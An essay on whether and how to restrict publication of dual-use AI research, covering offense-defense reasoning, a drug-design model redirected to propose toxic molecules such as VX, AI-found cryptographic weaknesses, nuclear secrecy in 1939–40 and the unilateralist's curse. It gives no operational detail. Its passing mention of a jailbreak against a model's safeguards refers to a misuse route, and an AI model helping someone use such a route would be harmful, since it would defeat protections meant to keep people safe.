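# Publication restrictions on dual-use AI research and researchers' influence once access is controlled

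## What can be withheld, by whom, and what influence means

Dual-use research produces results that people can use directly for serious harm as well as for benefit. For example, a technique for finding software weaknesses helps both the engineers who repair them and the intruders who exploit them. Scientists, their employers and governments therefore sometimes withhold some or all of such results. The physicists who built the first atomic bombs worked under strict secrecy, and biologists have argued about restraint since the 1970s. In AI, the debate began in February 2019, when OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a model that writes text. The debate is about power as well as safety, because the person who decides who sees the work is often not the one who did it.

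Without the word "directly", the definition would cover most of science, because almost any knowledge can contribute to harm by some route. American biosecurity policy had the same limit. The federal policy of 2012 covered life sciences research that one could reasonably expect to yield knowledge or products that could be directly misapplied, posing a significant threat to health, agriculture, the environment or national security. This is the description in *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from ASPR, the preparedness office of the US health department. Federal oversight at the time covered only 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment. In July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* replaced that line of policies and moved from a fixed list to a judgement of risk.

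Neither document contains a test for AI work. The older policy covered only biology. The new one does not prohibit purely computational research, even when a model designs novel biological agents, unless a foreign country, institution or person of concern takes part. It applies once a federally funded proposal includes making the agent in a laboratory.

### Publishing, releasing and granting access

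Publishing a finding means making a claim, and some grounds for it, available for anyone to read. A laboratory releases a model when it lets other people use the working system. It can do either without the other. For example, it can describe a model in detail without letting outsiders run it, or sell access to a model while disclosing almost nothing about how it works.

Models reach the public in two main ways. When a model has open weights, anyone can download and run its trained parameters, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. A hosted model stays on its developer's machines, and users send it requests through a website or an API, an interface for other programs. The developer can therefore monitor a hosted model's use or withdraw it after release. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic switched off two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every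 customer. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), it had also begun to keep Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attempts at misuse. No developer can do these things with copies of a model that others have already downloaded. In *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, the law professor Crootof (2019) concluded more generally that researchers can always release work later but can never call it back.

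Granting access is a separate act. Under controlled access, a gatekeeper decides who may see or use a result or model, and on what terms. For example, an outside assessor may read an unpublished report, or a few companies may use an unreleased model. Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to a group of key partners (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*). *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which trusted academic or government institutions would reach AI systems engaged in sensitive research only through monitored interfaces, after identity checks and with detailed audits of what they did.

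A publication restriction is any rule or choice that delays, redacts or prevents the public release of a result. Researchers routinely make such choices without calling them restrictions. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, divided release into content, timing and distribution, and observed that few laboratories always publish a system that a reader can run. The reasons are often practical or commercial. Release decisions therefore usually can't be described as simply open or closed.

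### What one paper could leave out

Suppose that a university team trains a model to read a program's source code and report flaws through which an intruder could break in. It works, and it finds flaws in widely used software that nobody had reported. The team writes a paper, from which it could omit any of the following:

- The fact of success. If the team stays silent, other researchers do not learn that the thing is possible, and software makers do not learn that they should hurry. Silence can still have a point. Partnership on AI, an organisation that develops publication guidance with companies and researchers, warns that even the news of a new capability could sometimes be dangerous.
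- The method. The reader learns that the model works and cannot see why, so cannot improve on it or find the error in the reasoning. This is a matter of degree, since authors can describe a method in a paragraph or in forty pages.
- The code. A reader who knows the method must write the software again, and if the copy fails, cannot tell whether the fault lies in the paper or in the copy. Some code is also riskier than other code: Partnership on AI contrasts a program that trains a model on one graphics processor with a program that scales easily to hundreds.
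- The weights. Without them the reader has to repeat the training, and pay for it, before examining the model at all. With them, the reader can run the model while knowing little about how the team made it.
- The data. The reader cannot check whether the test flaws had already appeared in the training material, in which case the model may have remembered them. A small sample would allow some checking.
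- The test details. These include which programs the team tried, how many attempts each flaw took and how many alarms were false. Without them the reader has to take the success rate on trust. Some of them are dangerous only for a while. A list of unrepaired flaws is worth a great deal to an intruder today, and much less once everybody has installed the repairs.

Which details are worth withholding depends on whom the team fears will misuse them. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) distinguish three hazards on this basis in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*. A product hazard is software ready for harmful use, which helps people with almost no skill. A data hazard is detailed material such as code or a trained model, which helps people who have some skill but lack first-rate researchers. An attention hazard is the idea itself, presented to someone who had not thought of it. Staying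 silent about the research reduces an attention hazard, which withholding the weights does not, but silence may also prevent the public concern that would have pushed software makers to act.

Leaving out the practical parts of a paper also hurts honest readers. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) ranks what AI researchers can disclose, from basic insights to easy-to-use tools. It notes that a paper without code or tools is harder for both weak attackers and weak defenders to apply, and that such a paper often prompts further work that makes the research easier to apply anyway.

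*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) studies how people can plant material online so that AI search services cite it. It draws the line between measurements and tools, publishing its measurements but withholding the templates for generating such material. It argues that because firms already sell this kind of manipulation, defenders have more to learn from the measurements than manipulators do. This argument is plausible, but the researchers were judging their own paper.

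Other researchers would restrict access to data. Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed, in the journal *Science*, limits on public access to a narrow band of new and sensitive pathogen data, from which future models might learn to design viruses. The proposal's weak point is how to define that narrow band. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, one of its authors, said that no expert-backed framework yet identifies which datasets pose a meaningful risk.

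### Who restricts, and for what reasons

Authors decide first whether to withhold their work, and at that stage they may be the only people who know there is anything to withhold. Their employer decides next. Ovadya and Whittlestone quote a 2019 statement by Google that it does not make its research available without first reviewing the potential for abuse. Google still controls access to its models as well. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 the company withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being.

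A journal or conference can refuse a paper or demand cuts. In 2012, as Partnership on AI recounts, *Nature* considered redacting parts of a paper on how bird flu could pass between mammals. AI conferences have used this power less. According to *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), the major ones neither assess dual-use risk systematically nor attach conditions to publication.

Funders have most of their power before the work begins. Under the July 2026 policy, the US government will not pay for research that makes biological agents more dangerous in any of seven listed ways. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules may lose federal life sciences money for up to five years. The government can also require grant recipients to limit information sharing. It only advises journals, suggesting that editors "could consider" a stricter review of risky manuscripts.

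The state can go further and order a company to restrict access. Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter on 12 June 2026 barring foreign nationals anywhere from using Mythos 5 or Fable 5 without US permission. It remained in dispute whether export controls, which are laws on what may pass to foreigners, can lawfully regulate access to a model. Some proposals would extend the state's reach to research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogued 28 ways to check compliance with an international halt on advanced AI, including official review before publication. It distinguishes "controlled" research, which scientists may do under monitoring, from "banned" research, which they may not do, so only controlled research would produce results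 to publish or withhold.

These powers overlap when a company restricts a model at the government's request. The White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI did so, but said that such a process should not become the long-term default.

People usually justify a restriction as a way to prevent harm, protect profit, or serve national security. National security differs from preventing harm because it concerns one country's advantage. The June order distinguished between users by nationality, as a rule about national advantage would. But the government's stated worry was a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards, which an American could use just as well.

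A single act of withholding can serve all of these purposes. A company that withholds a dangerous method also keeps it from competitors, and outsiders cannot tell which reason led to the decision. Partnership on AI worries that a firm might protect its intellectual property "under the guise of social responsibility". Crootof called this the pretext problem and proposed a partial remedy: researchers should disclose what a system can do and why they are holding it back, so that others can judge whether the reason is credible. This remedy fails for the first item on the list above, because outsiders cannot judge the reasons for concealing a success they have never heard of.

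### What influence means

A researcher has influence over a decision when something the researcher said, did or threatened to do changes the outcome. This test is hard to meet because no one can observe what would have happened otherwise. The evidence is nearly always indirect, such as a memo followed within days by a change of plan, or an official who later admits he changed his mind. Influence has four parts, and a person can have some without the others.

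The first part is information, because someone who does not know what the tests found, or that a decision is near, cannot object in time. Restrictions can take this information away even from the people who produced the work. The June order, for example, applied to foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff.

Voice means that decision-makers hear what the researcher thinks, so whether a researcher has it depends on who the decision-makers are. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* concerns staff at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, who are under non-disclosure agreements. A researcher with such a contract may be free to warn a manager but not a legislator.

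Researchers have a formal vote or veto less often than it appears. The 2026 biology policy requires institutions that propose potentially dangerous work to set up review bodies of at least five qualified members. A separate national body then examines the proposal and makes a recommendation, but the funding agency makes the award. Members of the institutional body may not have a conflict of interest with the research under review. This rule is sensible, but it means that the scientists who know the project best do not vote on it. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* suggests that authors attach conditions to their papers, for instance that nobody use the work in autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Such a condition gives authors only a voice in how their work is used unless somebody enforces it.

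The last part is the ability to leave or refuse. It gives researchers bargaining power, which is influence based on what they can withhold, such as labour, consent or silence. This power is greater when researchers are harder to replace. Scher estimated that plausibly thousands or tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI development, a pool small enough for a departure to harm an employer. He also expected AI systems to take over much of the research, which would make departures less harmful.

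Access to decision-makers provides at most the first two parts. Suppose the lead author of the imagined paper joins a company that has bought her model. She meets the chief executive every Monday, and he reads her memos. She asks for a six-month delay so software makers can repair the flaws. The company launches on the date its sales department had set before her first meeting, as it would have done without her. She is informed and he listens to her, but she has no vote, and a dozen colleagues could do her job.

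Something similar can happen to a whole company. Anthropic says it spent the weeks before Fable's launch testing the safeguards with the US government, a British government institute and private assessors, for thousands of hours in total, and that the order of 12 June then arrived without specific details of the concern. The government may have considered the tests and found them inadequate. Still, the weeks of joint testing did not prevent the order. The Commerce Department lifted it 18 days later, after talks in which, as Ghaffary and Eastland reported, Anthropic pledged to address security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models.

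Two questions remain. The first is when restricting dual-use AI research is justified, given how much each omission hinders honest readers and how much it actually keeps from attackers. The second is which of the four parts of influence the researchers who did the work keep once someone else controls access. A restriction may be justified and still leave the scientists who best understand the danger with no say over what happens next.

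## Whether publication helps attackers more than defenders

The usual case for withholding dual-use research is an argument from misuse, which has three premises:

1. The result helps people who intend harm.
2. Those people would not soon find it themselves.
3. The harm they do with it exceeds the harm that publication prevents by helping defenders.

If all three are true, publishing makes people less safe on balance. Critics have disputed each one. To settle such disputes, Shevlane and Dafoe propose weighing how much a disclosure adds to attackers' capacity to cause harm against how much it adds to defenders' capacity to limit it. They deliberately leave out the other benefits of publishing, such as economic growth, scientific progress and civilian control over science, so a paper can do badly on their test and still be worth publishing.

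### Whether attackers can use the result

Attackers benefit from published research only as far as they can absorb and apply it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call absorption and application capacity. This depends partly on receptiveness, meaning whether attackers will read and understand the work, given how much researchers disclose and through what channel. It also depends on sufficiency, since some publications contain everything an attacker needs and others are useless without a large investment and further expertise. The last component is transferability, or how easily someone can convert defensive knowledge into an attack, or the reverse. For example, a forger can learn what to avoid from the published design of a forgery detector.

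Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that researchers should judge a paper by the family of methods likely to follow from it. Critics often object that the published systems are too crude for real attackers. When OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 in 2019, some said its text was too hard to steer for anyone to automate a disinformation campaign with it. They had a point about GPT-2, but other teams soon built models, such as CTRL and Grover, that users could steer with details like an article's title. Shevlane and Dafoe's advice is good, but almost any paper can look dangerous to a reviewer who speculates freely about later methods. Reviewers need some evidence that the next step is a short one, as it was from GPT-2 to Grover.

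### Whether attackers would find it anyway

Withholding a result gives no protection against an attacker who gets it some other way. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession and say the attacker may discover the result independently, learn it from other attackers, or read it in another research group's paper.

Some AI researchers have argued that independent discovery is so easy that secrecy is futile. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and released their copy to make this point. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that one should consider everyone who might do harm, not only the most capable. A state's disinformation agency may employ people who can repeat the research, but many smaller groups have less talent and computing power. They add that many more people can rebuild a system from a paper than could have had the original idea. The Brown students could draw on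 what OpenAI had already published about GPT-2, so their success is much weaker evidence about withholding ideas than about withholding weights.

Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to apply a result but not skilled enough to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what researchers release. A difficult insight matters most to strong teams that had almost reached it themselves, while code or trained weights matter most to teams with less skill or money.

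The possibility that another group will publish is more contentious. Researchers often say that a rival will announce the same thing in a few months, so their own restraint would change nothing. Shevlane and Dafoe think authors should disregard this argument and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This rule makes sense because if every group excuses itself by pointing at the others, they all publish, even where joint restraint would have worked. The rule suits a journal or a funder, which decides for many authors at once. It is less convincing for a lone team that knows a rival's paper is already in press, since withholding its own paper would deprive honest readers of the work without protecting anyone.

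### Whether defenders gain more

Defenders often have to understand an attack before they can prepare for it, so many researchers see the danger of a piece of research as a reason to publish it. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, at first criticised OpenAI's delay, saying such models were not dangerous. When his own team released one, he accepted that they were dangerous but argued that this favoured openness, because researchers needed the tools to expose and guard against misuse. The University of Washington team that built Grover, which generates fake news articles, gave a similar reason for publishing its code.

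In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, whether this objection succeeds in a given case depends on five factors. One is counterfactual possession, which applies to defenders as well as attackers because defenders gain little from an insight they would have reached anyway or a warning about a danger they already knew. Another is absorption and application capacity, which also applies to defenders because a defence protects no one if nobody can build it from the paper. A third is resources for solution-finding, meaning how many more people or organisations will work on a defence after publication.

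The remaining two factors are whether an effective solution is available and how difficult and costly it is to propagate. Sometimes a superficial change removes the weakness, and sometimes the weakness lies in the foundations of the system. Detecting an attack may be enough to stop or deter it, or the attack may be powerful enough to overwhelm any defence. Propagating a solution is easier for a website, whose operator can change the code for every visitor at once, than for door locks, which nobody can change across a whole city at once.

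Some dangers have no adequate fix. Medicine still has no vaccine against HIV, and research on making another virus resist vaccination as HIV does would give defenders little to work with. Nothing adequately protects a city from a nuclear bomb, and a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build better shelters. In other cases a fix exists but few people will pay for it. In 2003 the researcher Matt Blaze published a way to derive a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which meant replacing locks by hand in buildings all over the world. Locksmiths called Blaze irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing flaws was normal.

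### Why software flaws are a poor guide

The AI debate took many of its assumptions from computer security. Security researchers who find a flaw usually warn the software's maker first and tell the public later. OpenAI called its handling of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from that field. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, used the same comparison to criticize OpenAI. He pointed out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing, whereas OpenAI was waiting several.

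Disclosing a software flaw often favours defence because the flaw is comparatively easy to fix. The maker can often write a patch within weeks, automatic updates often install it for users, and the patch removes the flaw completely. Secrecy would also give users little protection, because attackers are fairly likely to find the flaw themselves. Software has a constant supply of flaws, and finding one is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.

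Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse more often exploits the way people deal with one another. In one case, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. They exploited people's trust in voices they recognise, a habit that no software patch can remove and that few people would want to lose. Some researchers proposed warning the public about machine-written text, but people who learn to distrust what they read may also stop believing things that are true.

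Automatic detection can help defenders, but it has limits. The Grover team found that once a detector had filtered out the articles it could recognise, the rest were harder to catch unless the detector could train on many of them. In the telephone case, even a good detector might have to monitor people's calls and would sometimes flag honest ones. A defender like Facebook employs many AI researchers who may well find the relevant insight themselves, so publication helps it less. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing is bad for security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security.

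They wrote in 2020, with synthetic text and speech in mind. AI models have since become good at finding software flaws, and the old comparison fits that kind of misuse much better because the damage falls on code that somebody can patch. The CyberWire reported that one update of Mozilla's Firefox browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the company had identified using Anthropic's Mythos. Mozilla argued that making all flaws cheap to find erodes the advantage of attackers who could spend months looking for a single one. That is plausible for a browser with a paid security team and automatic updates, but less so for old software that nobody maintains. Mozilla also got its help through controlled access, so its experience supports informing defenders more clearly than it supports publishing.

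### A worked example

To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose attackers use a published result in 10 attempts at misuse, each causing 5 units of harm. They would have made eight of these attempts anyway, because they would have obtained the result elsewhere, so publication adds two attempts and 10 units of harm. Publication also enables defences that avert 12 units, so overall it reduces harm by 2 units.

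Researchers could instead tell only the defenders. If this provides three quarters of the defensive benefit and leads to no new attacks, it lowers harm by 9. In this example, publishing is better than silence, but telling only the defenders is better than either.

Now suppose that attackers would have made only 50% of the attempts without publication. Publication then adds five attempts, or 25 units of harm, and the defences still avert 12, so publishing raises harm by 13. The table gives the total harm in each case.

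| What the authors do | If 80% of attempts would happen anyway | If 50% would happen anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 40 | 25 |
| Publish | 38 | 38 |
| Tell only defenders | 31 | 16 |

Publishing leads to the same total in both columns. The columns differ in how much harm would have occurred without publication, which no one can observe once the paper is out. With these numbers, publishing is better than silence only if attackers would have made more than 76% of the attempts anyway, and better than telling defenders alone only if they would have made more than 94%. Researchers can rarely estimate this share to within a few percentage points, so an estimate near 76% doesn't settle whether to publish or stay silent.

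The disagreement about rival groups can change the decision to publish. Suppose that 50 of the 80 percentage points come from attackers' own discoveries and the other 30 from papers that rivals would publish. Researchers who count both would publish, while those who follow Shevlane and Dafoe's rule and ignore the rivals' papers would use 50% and stay silent.

Telling only defenders looks best in both columns partly because the example assumes that nobody leaks. Suppose a leak would enable every new attack and add nothing to defence. In the 50% case, telling defenders is then better than silence only if the chance of a leak is below 36%, since 36% of the 25 additional units equals the 9 that the defenders avert. That chance presumably grows with the number of defenders who have to know.

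### A drug-design model turned to toxic molecules

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) describes an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that used a model to propose molecules for new medicines. A Swiss institute that works on protection against chemical and biological weapons had invited the company to speak about how its technology could be misused. To prepare, the researchers made the model, which normally avoided toxic molecules, seek them instead. In less than six hours it produced about 40,000 molecules that scored above the researchers' threshold. These included the nerve agent VX and other known chemical weapons, as well as new molecules that the model predicted to be even more toxic. The researchers did not make or test any of them.

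They reported that this had worked and how long it took, and described their method in general terms, but did not publish the new molecules or release the altered model.

On sufficiency, the paper gives an attacker little, because turning a molecule's design into a weapon takes trained chemists, equipment and materials that governments control. Counterfactual possession is harder to judge. The researchers used public toxicity data and widely known methods, so a competent team that had the idea could probably have repeated the work without their paper. But the researchers admitted that the idea had never occurred to them before the invitation, even though they were specialists. Some attackers may not have thought of it either until they read the paper.

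For the same reason, the alarm was valuable to defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe consider an alarm redundant when everyone already knows the danger, but here many of the people who built such models apparently did not. The available defences are only partial. No patch stops a drug-design model from being useful to a poisoner, because the model has to predict toxicity in order to avoid it. Lists of controlled chemicals cannot include a molecule that no one has described. Developers can restrict who uses their models, one of the measures the authors proposed, and suppliers can check who is buying ingredients.

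The authors' choice of what to release fits this balance well. Other companies could act on the warning without seeing the new structures, which would have been most useful to someone trying to make one of the molecules. Withholding the structures also prevented outside chemists from checking whether the molecules were as dangerous as the model predicted. The authors could have partly addressed this by showing the list to a few toxicologists in confidence. Whether the paper gave anyone the idea of misusing such a model is unknown and would be very hard to find out.

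### The encryption warnings of December 2026

Late in 2026, AI companies had to decide what to disclose about discoveries in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data secret and verifies who sent it. Much of the world's encryption relies on two older methods, RSA and elliptic curves, which a large enough quantum computer could break. No publicly known quantum computer is that large. In 2024 the US standards institute, NIST, published "post-quantum" replacements meant to withstand quantum attacks. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on mathematical objects called structured lattices.

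On 30 November Anthropic published four papers with results that unreleased Claude models had found. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026) reproduced the company's statement. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA faster than earlier methods, but only for keys much larger than any in use. For keys of the sizes in use, it is much slower than existing attacks. After showing drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government, Anthropic released what it called "the most impactful full papers and proofs" so that others could test them.

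The factors favour that decision. An attacker would need a large quantum computer, which nobody is known to have, and a vastly better algorithm. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), a panel of 21 researchers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, estimated that breaking today's standards with the attack would take a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long. Defenders, however, learned something they could use. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reported that the panel expected others to improve the attack soon and asked NIST to prioritise standards built on more varied mathematics. Publication also let outsiders correct exaggerated fears. A day after the papers appeared, Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's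 lattice cryptography results* (2026), written for the security company Trail of Bits, explained that the results did not break lattice-based cryptography.

The next announcement, on 2 December, came with no papers. In a joint statement with two other federal offices, the NSA, the US intelligence agency responsible for codebreaking and protecting government communications, said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use, but that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". A separate NSA advisory used stronger language, calling the discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft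 and OpenAI, then backed the government's call to adopt post-quantum standards as soon as possible. The joint statement does not name the affected systems or describe the discoveries, and neither does the advisory, according to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, so outsiders cannot establish what the companies found or withheld.

There were hints that the trouble lay in the older methods. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed but could not yet give all the details. When a user asked what was vulnerable, he said to assume anything that used RSA or elliptic curves, according to The Straits Times' *‘Do not ignore this’: Tech giants urge encryption overhaul after AI warning*. An investor quoted in The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research*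 (2026) also observed that the NSA was still recommending lattice-based encryption, which would be odd if a serious flaw in lattices had caused the alarm. But Prince may only have been restating the known danger from quantum computers. Experts interviewed for Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

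If the hints are right and a company has found a better attack on RSA or elliptic curves, there is a strong case for withholding the method, at least for a time. Organisations can install existing replacements without knowing how the attack works, so the details would help attackers far more than they would help most defenders, as with the centrifuge and the bunker.

Installing the replacements, however, takes much longer than patching an ordinary software flaw. The NSA told operators of national security systems to list every place where they depend on vulnerable cryptography and to plan for new hardware where necessary, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. Some devices check their own basic software with algorithms that may be difficult or impossible to change after purchase. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*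 adds that operators should isolate and monitor whatever they cannot fix immediately. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* notes that British guidance gives large organisations until 2035 to finish. Reports conflict on the American federal deadline, which is 2030 in The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* and 2035 in Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat*. On either date, the month or so that researchers often allow for a software patch would be far too short.

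Some of the harm cannot be fixed. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt once they are able. Better encryption can protect data sent from now on, but not the copies adversaries already have.

Withholding the details also has drawbacks. An organisation that doesn't know what is wrong cannot tell which systems to replace first, or whether the danger justifies the expense. It may also doubt the warning. Rumours had already spread in the days before the November papers, after an Anthropic engineer posted an unexplained link to the review panel's website. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, afterwards asked why the company had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle", according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger': Anthropic releases lattice cryptography research* (2026). Attackers learn even from a vague warning that there is something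 to find, and Prince's reply may have shown them where to look. Thieves could also target any codebreaking algorithm held by an AI laboratory, as CBS News pointed out.

Anthropic had foreseen the problem. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected a system in use, but CyberScoop reported that the company asked at the time how researchers should react if a model found a flaw that immediately affected real systems. HAWK was an easy case because Anthropic could tell the scheme's developers before publishing, as The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* reports it did, and they had no deployed systems to repair. RSA and elliptic curves, however, are used in banks, governments,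 phones and websites everywhere. A company could brief a few governments and large technology firms about a flaw in them, but it could not explain the flaw to everyone who had to fix it without, in effect, publishing it.

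## Whether withholding keeps a result from spreading

Even when a result is worth withholding, attackers may get it through independent discovery, a leak or a colleague who publishes anyway. Physicists studying uranium worried about all three in 1939 and 1940, when they tried to keep research on the nuclear chain reaction out of the journals. Their first attempt failed, but their second largely succeeded.

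### The chain reaction and the journals, 1939–40

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, proposed the silence. In 1933 he had imagined a reaction in which a neutron strikes an atomic nucleus and frees two more, which strike other nuclei. By 1935 he was urging physicists to share dangerous results only within Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. He had no evidence that any element behaved this way, and the mechanisms he had in mind would not have worked. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian described him to Grace as "half-crank and half-visionary".

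In December 1938 researchers found that neutrons can split uranium. Nobody yet knew whether each split, or fission, freed enough new neutrons to keep a reaction going. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart used letters, cables and interviews to reconstruct what followed. Szilard, by then in New York, asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep fission work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst.

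Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a rival group in Paris, and said a cable would follow if the Americans agreed on any steps. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own experiments and did not mention secrecy. No cable came, so in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia group had just found the same thing independently. German troops entered what remained of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, and a few days later Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi to hold back the group's papers. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to follow the majority. When he saw the French paper, he thought there was no secret left. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission frees, which was the crucial number.

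At the end of March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that physicists send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, and that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would meanwhile exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists and a group in Washington agreed. Niels Bohr doubted both that fission could cause a devastating explosion and that anyone could keep such results from the military, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait.

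Joliot's team refused, for several reasons:

- They expected industrial reactors long before bombs. They were right about the bombs that physicists then imagined, which needed tons of natural uranium.
- Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy.
- They doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, which seemed to come from two refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. If others published first, the French could lose both the credit and the money for further research.
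- They thought that copies of the manuscripts would reach Germany and the Soviet Union, where scientists surely understood the importance of chain reactions already.
- An American press release had wrongly described their March result as a confirmation of earlier work in Washington, so they believed the news was already out.

In April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

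Weart's judgement that the effort "failed disastrously" seems too strong. Silence would probably have gained only some months, since two groups had found the neutrons within weeks of each other and, according to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), it was common knowledge at the time that a bomb had come closer. Silence might also have delayed the British work, and Wellerstein regards a British report of 1941 as the real turning point in the American bomb programme.

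### What the later silence changed

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. When Szilard asked a government committee for help in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Szilard had already withheld a paper of his own on reactor design, and he persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back his doctoral thesis. He recognised that withholding work disadvantaged people without an established name, and proposed paying them compensation.

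The gap closed after two Berkeley physicists published a letter in June 1940. Without realising it, they had described the first step towards making plutonium, which can fuel a bomb, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then asked journal editors to send papers on fission to a committee of physicists before printing them. The committee let harmless papers through and held the rest, which Breit expected to publish eventually with their original dates. Within a few weeks it controlled everything American physicists published on fission, and the government played no part. By then, more than a year had passed since Joliot's refusal, and German troops were defeating France.

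The best evidence that the silence mattered concerns graphite, a form of carbon. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Fermi and Anderson found that graphite absorbed extremely few. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi lost his temper, but he kept the result secret after George Pegram, the physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, also asked him to. Later that year German scientists measured graphite themselves and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough.

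Weart thinks that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. It would at least have given the Germans a reason to repeat their measurement. But a working reactor was only one step towards a bomb, and the American project eventually cost $2 billion. Secrecy also misled allies. According to Weart, the British followed French scientists who had escaped to England and also considered carbon an unlikely choice.

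When researchers in a field that publishes freely suddenly stop publishing, attentive readers can tell where to look. By the usual account, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov looked through foreign journals early in 1942, noticed that the leading fission researchers had stopped publishing, and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. His letter may not have mattered much, because Soviet spies had already reported on the British project.

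The self-censorship also lasted longer than its founders intended, since they thought the early stages were temporary. Wellerstein traces a gradual change from individual restraint to review by physicists, then to civilian government secrecy and, by 1943, to army control. Bernstein notes in *Secrets*, a review of Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy, that the discoverers of plutonium submitted their findings to a journal during the war, which published them only after it ended.

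### When any one team can release

In 1939 nearly everyone Szilard's group approached had agreed to wait, but one team's refusal was enough to end the plan. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the general problem, which they call the unilateralist's curse, in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose several teams care only about the common good, and each can release something that would in fact do harm. Each team estimates the value of releasing it, with some random error. The most optimistic team then decides for everyone, even if the average estimate is right.

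If each of N teams has a probability p of wrongly judging release safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With eleven teams and a 10% chance of error each, the chance that all of them judge correctly is 0.9¹¹, or about 31%, so the chance of a harmful release is about 69%. If at least six teams must judge release safe before anyone releases, the chance falls to about 0.03%.

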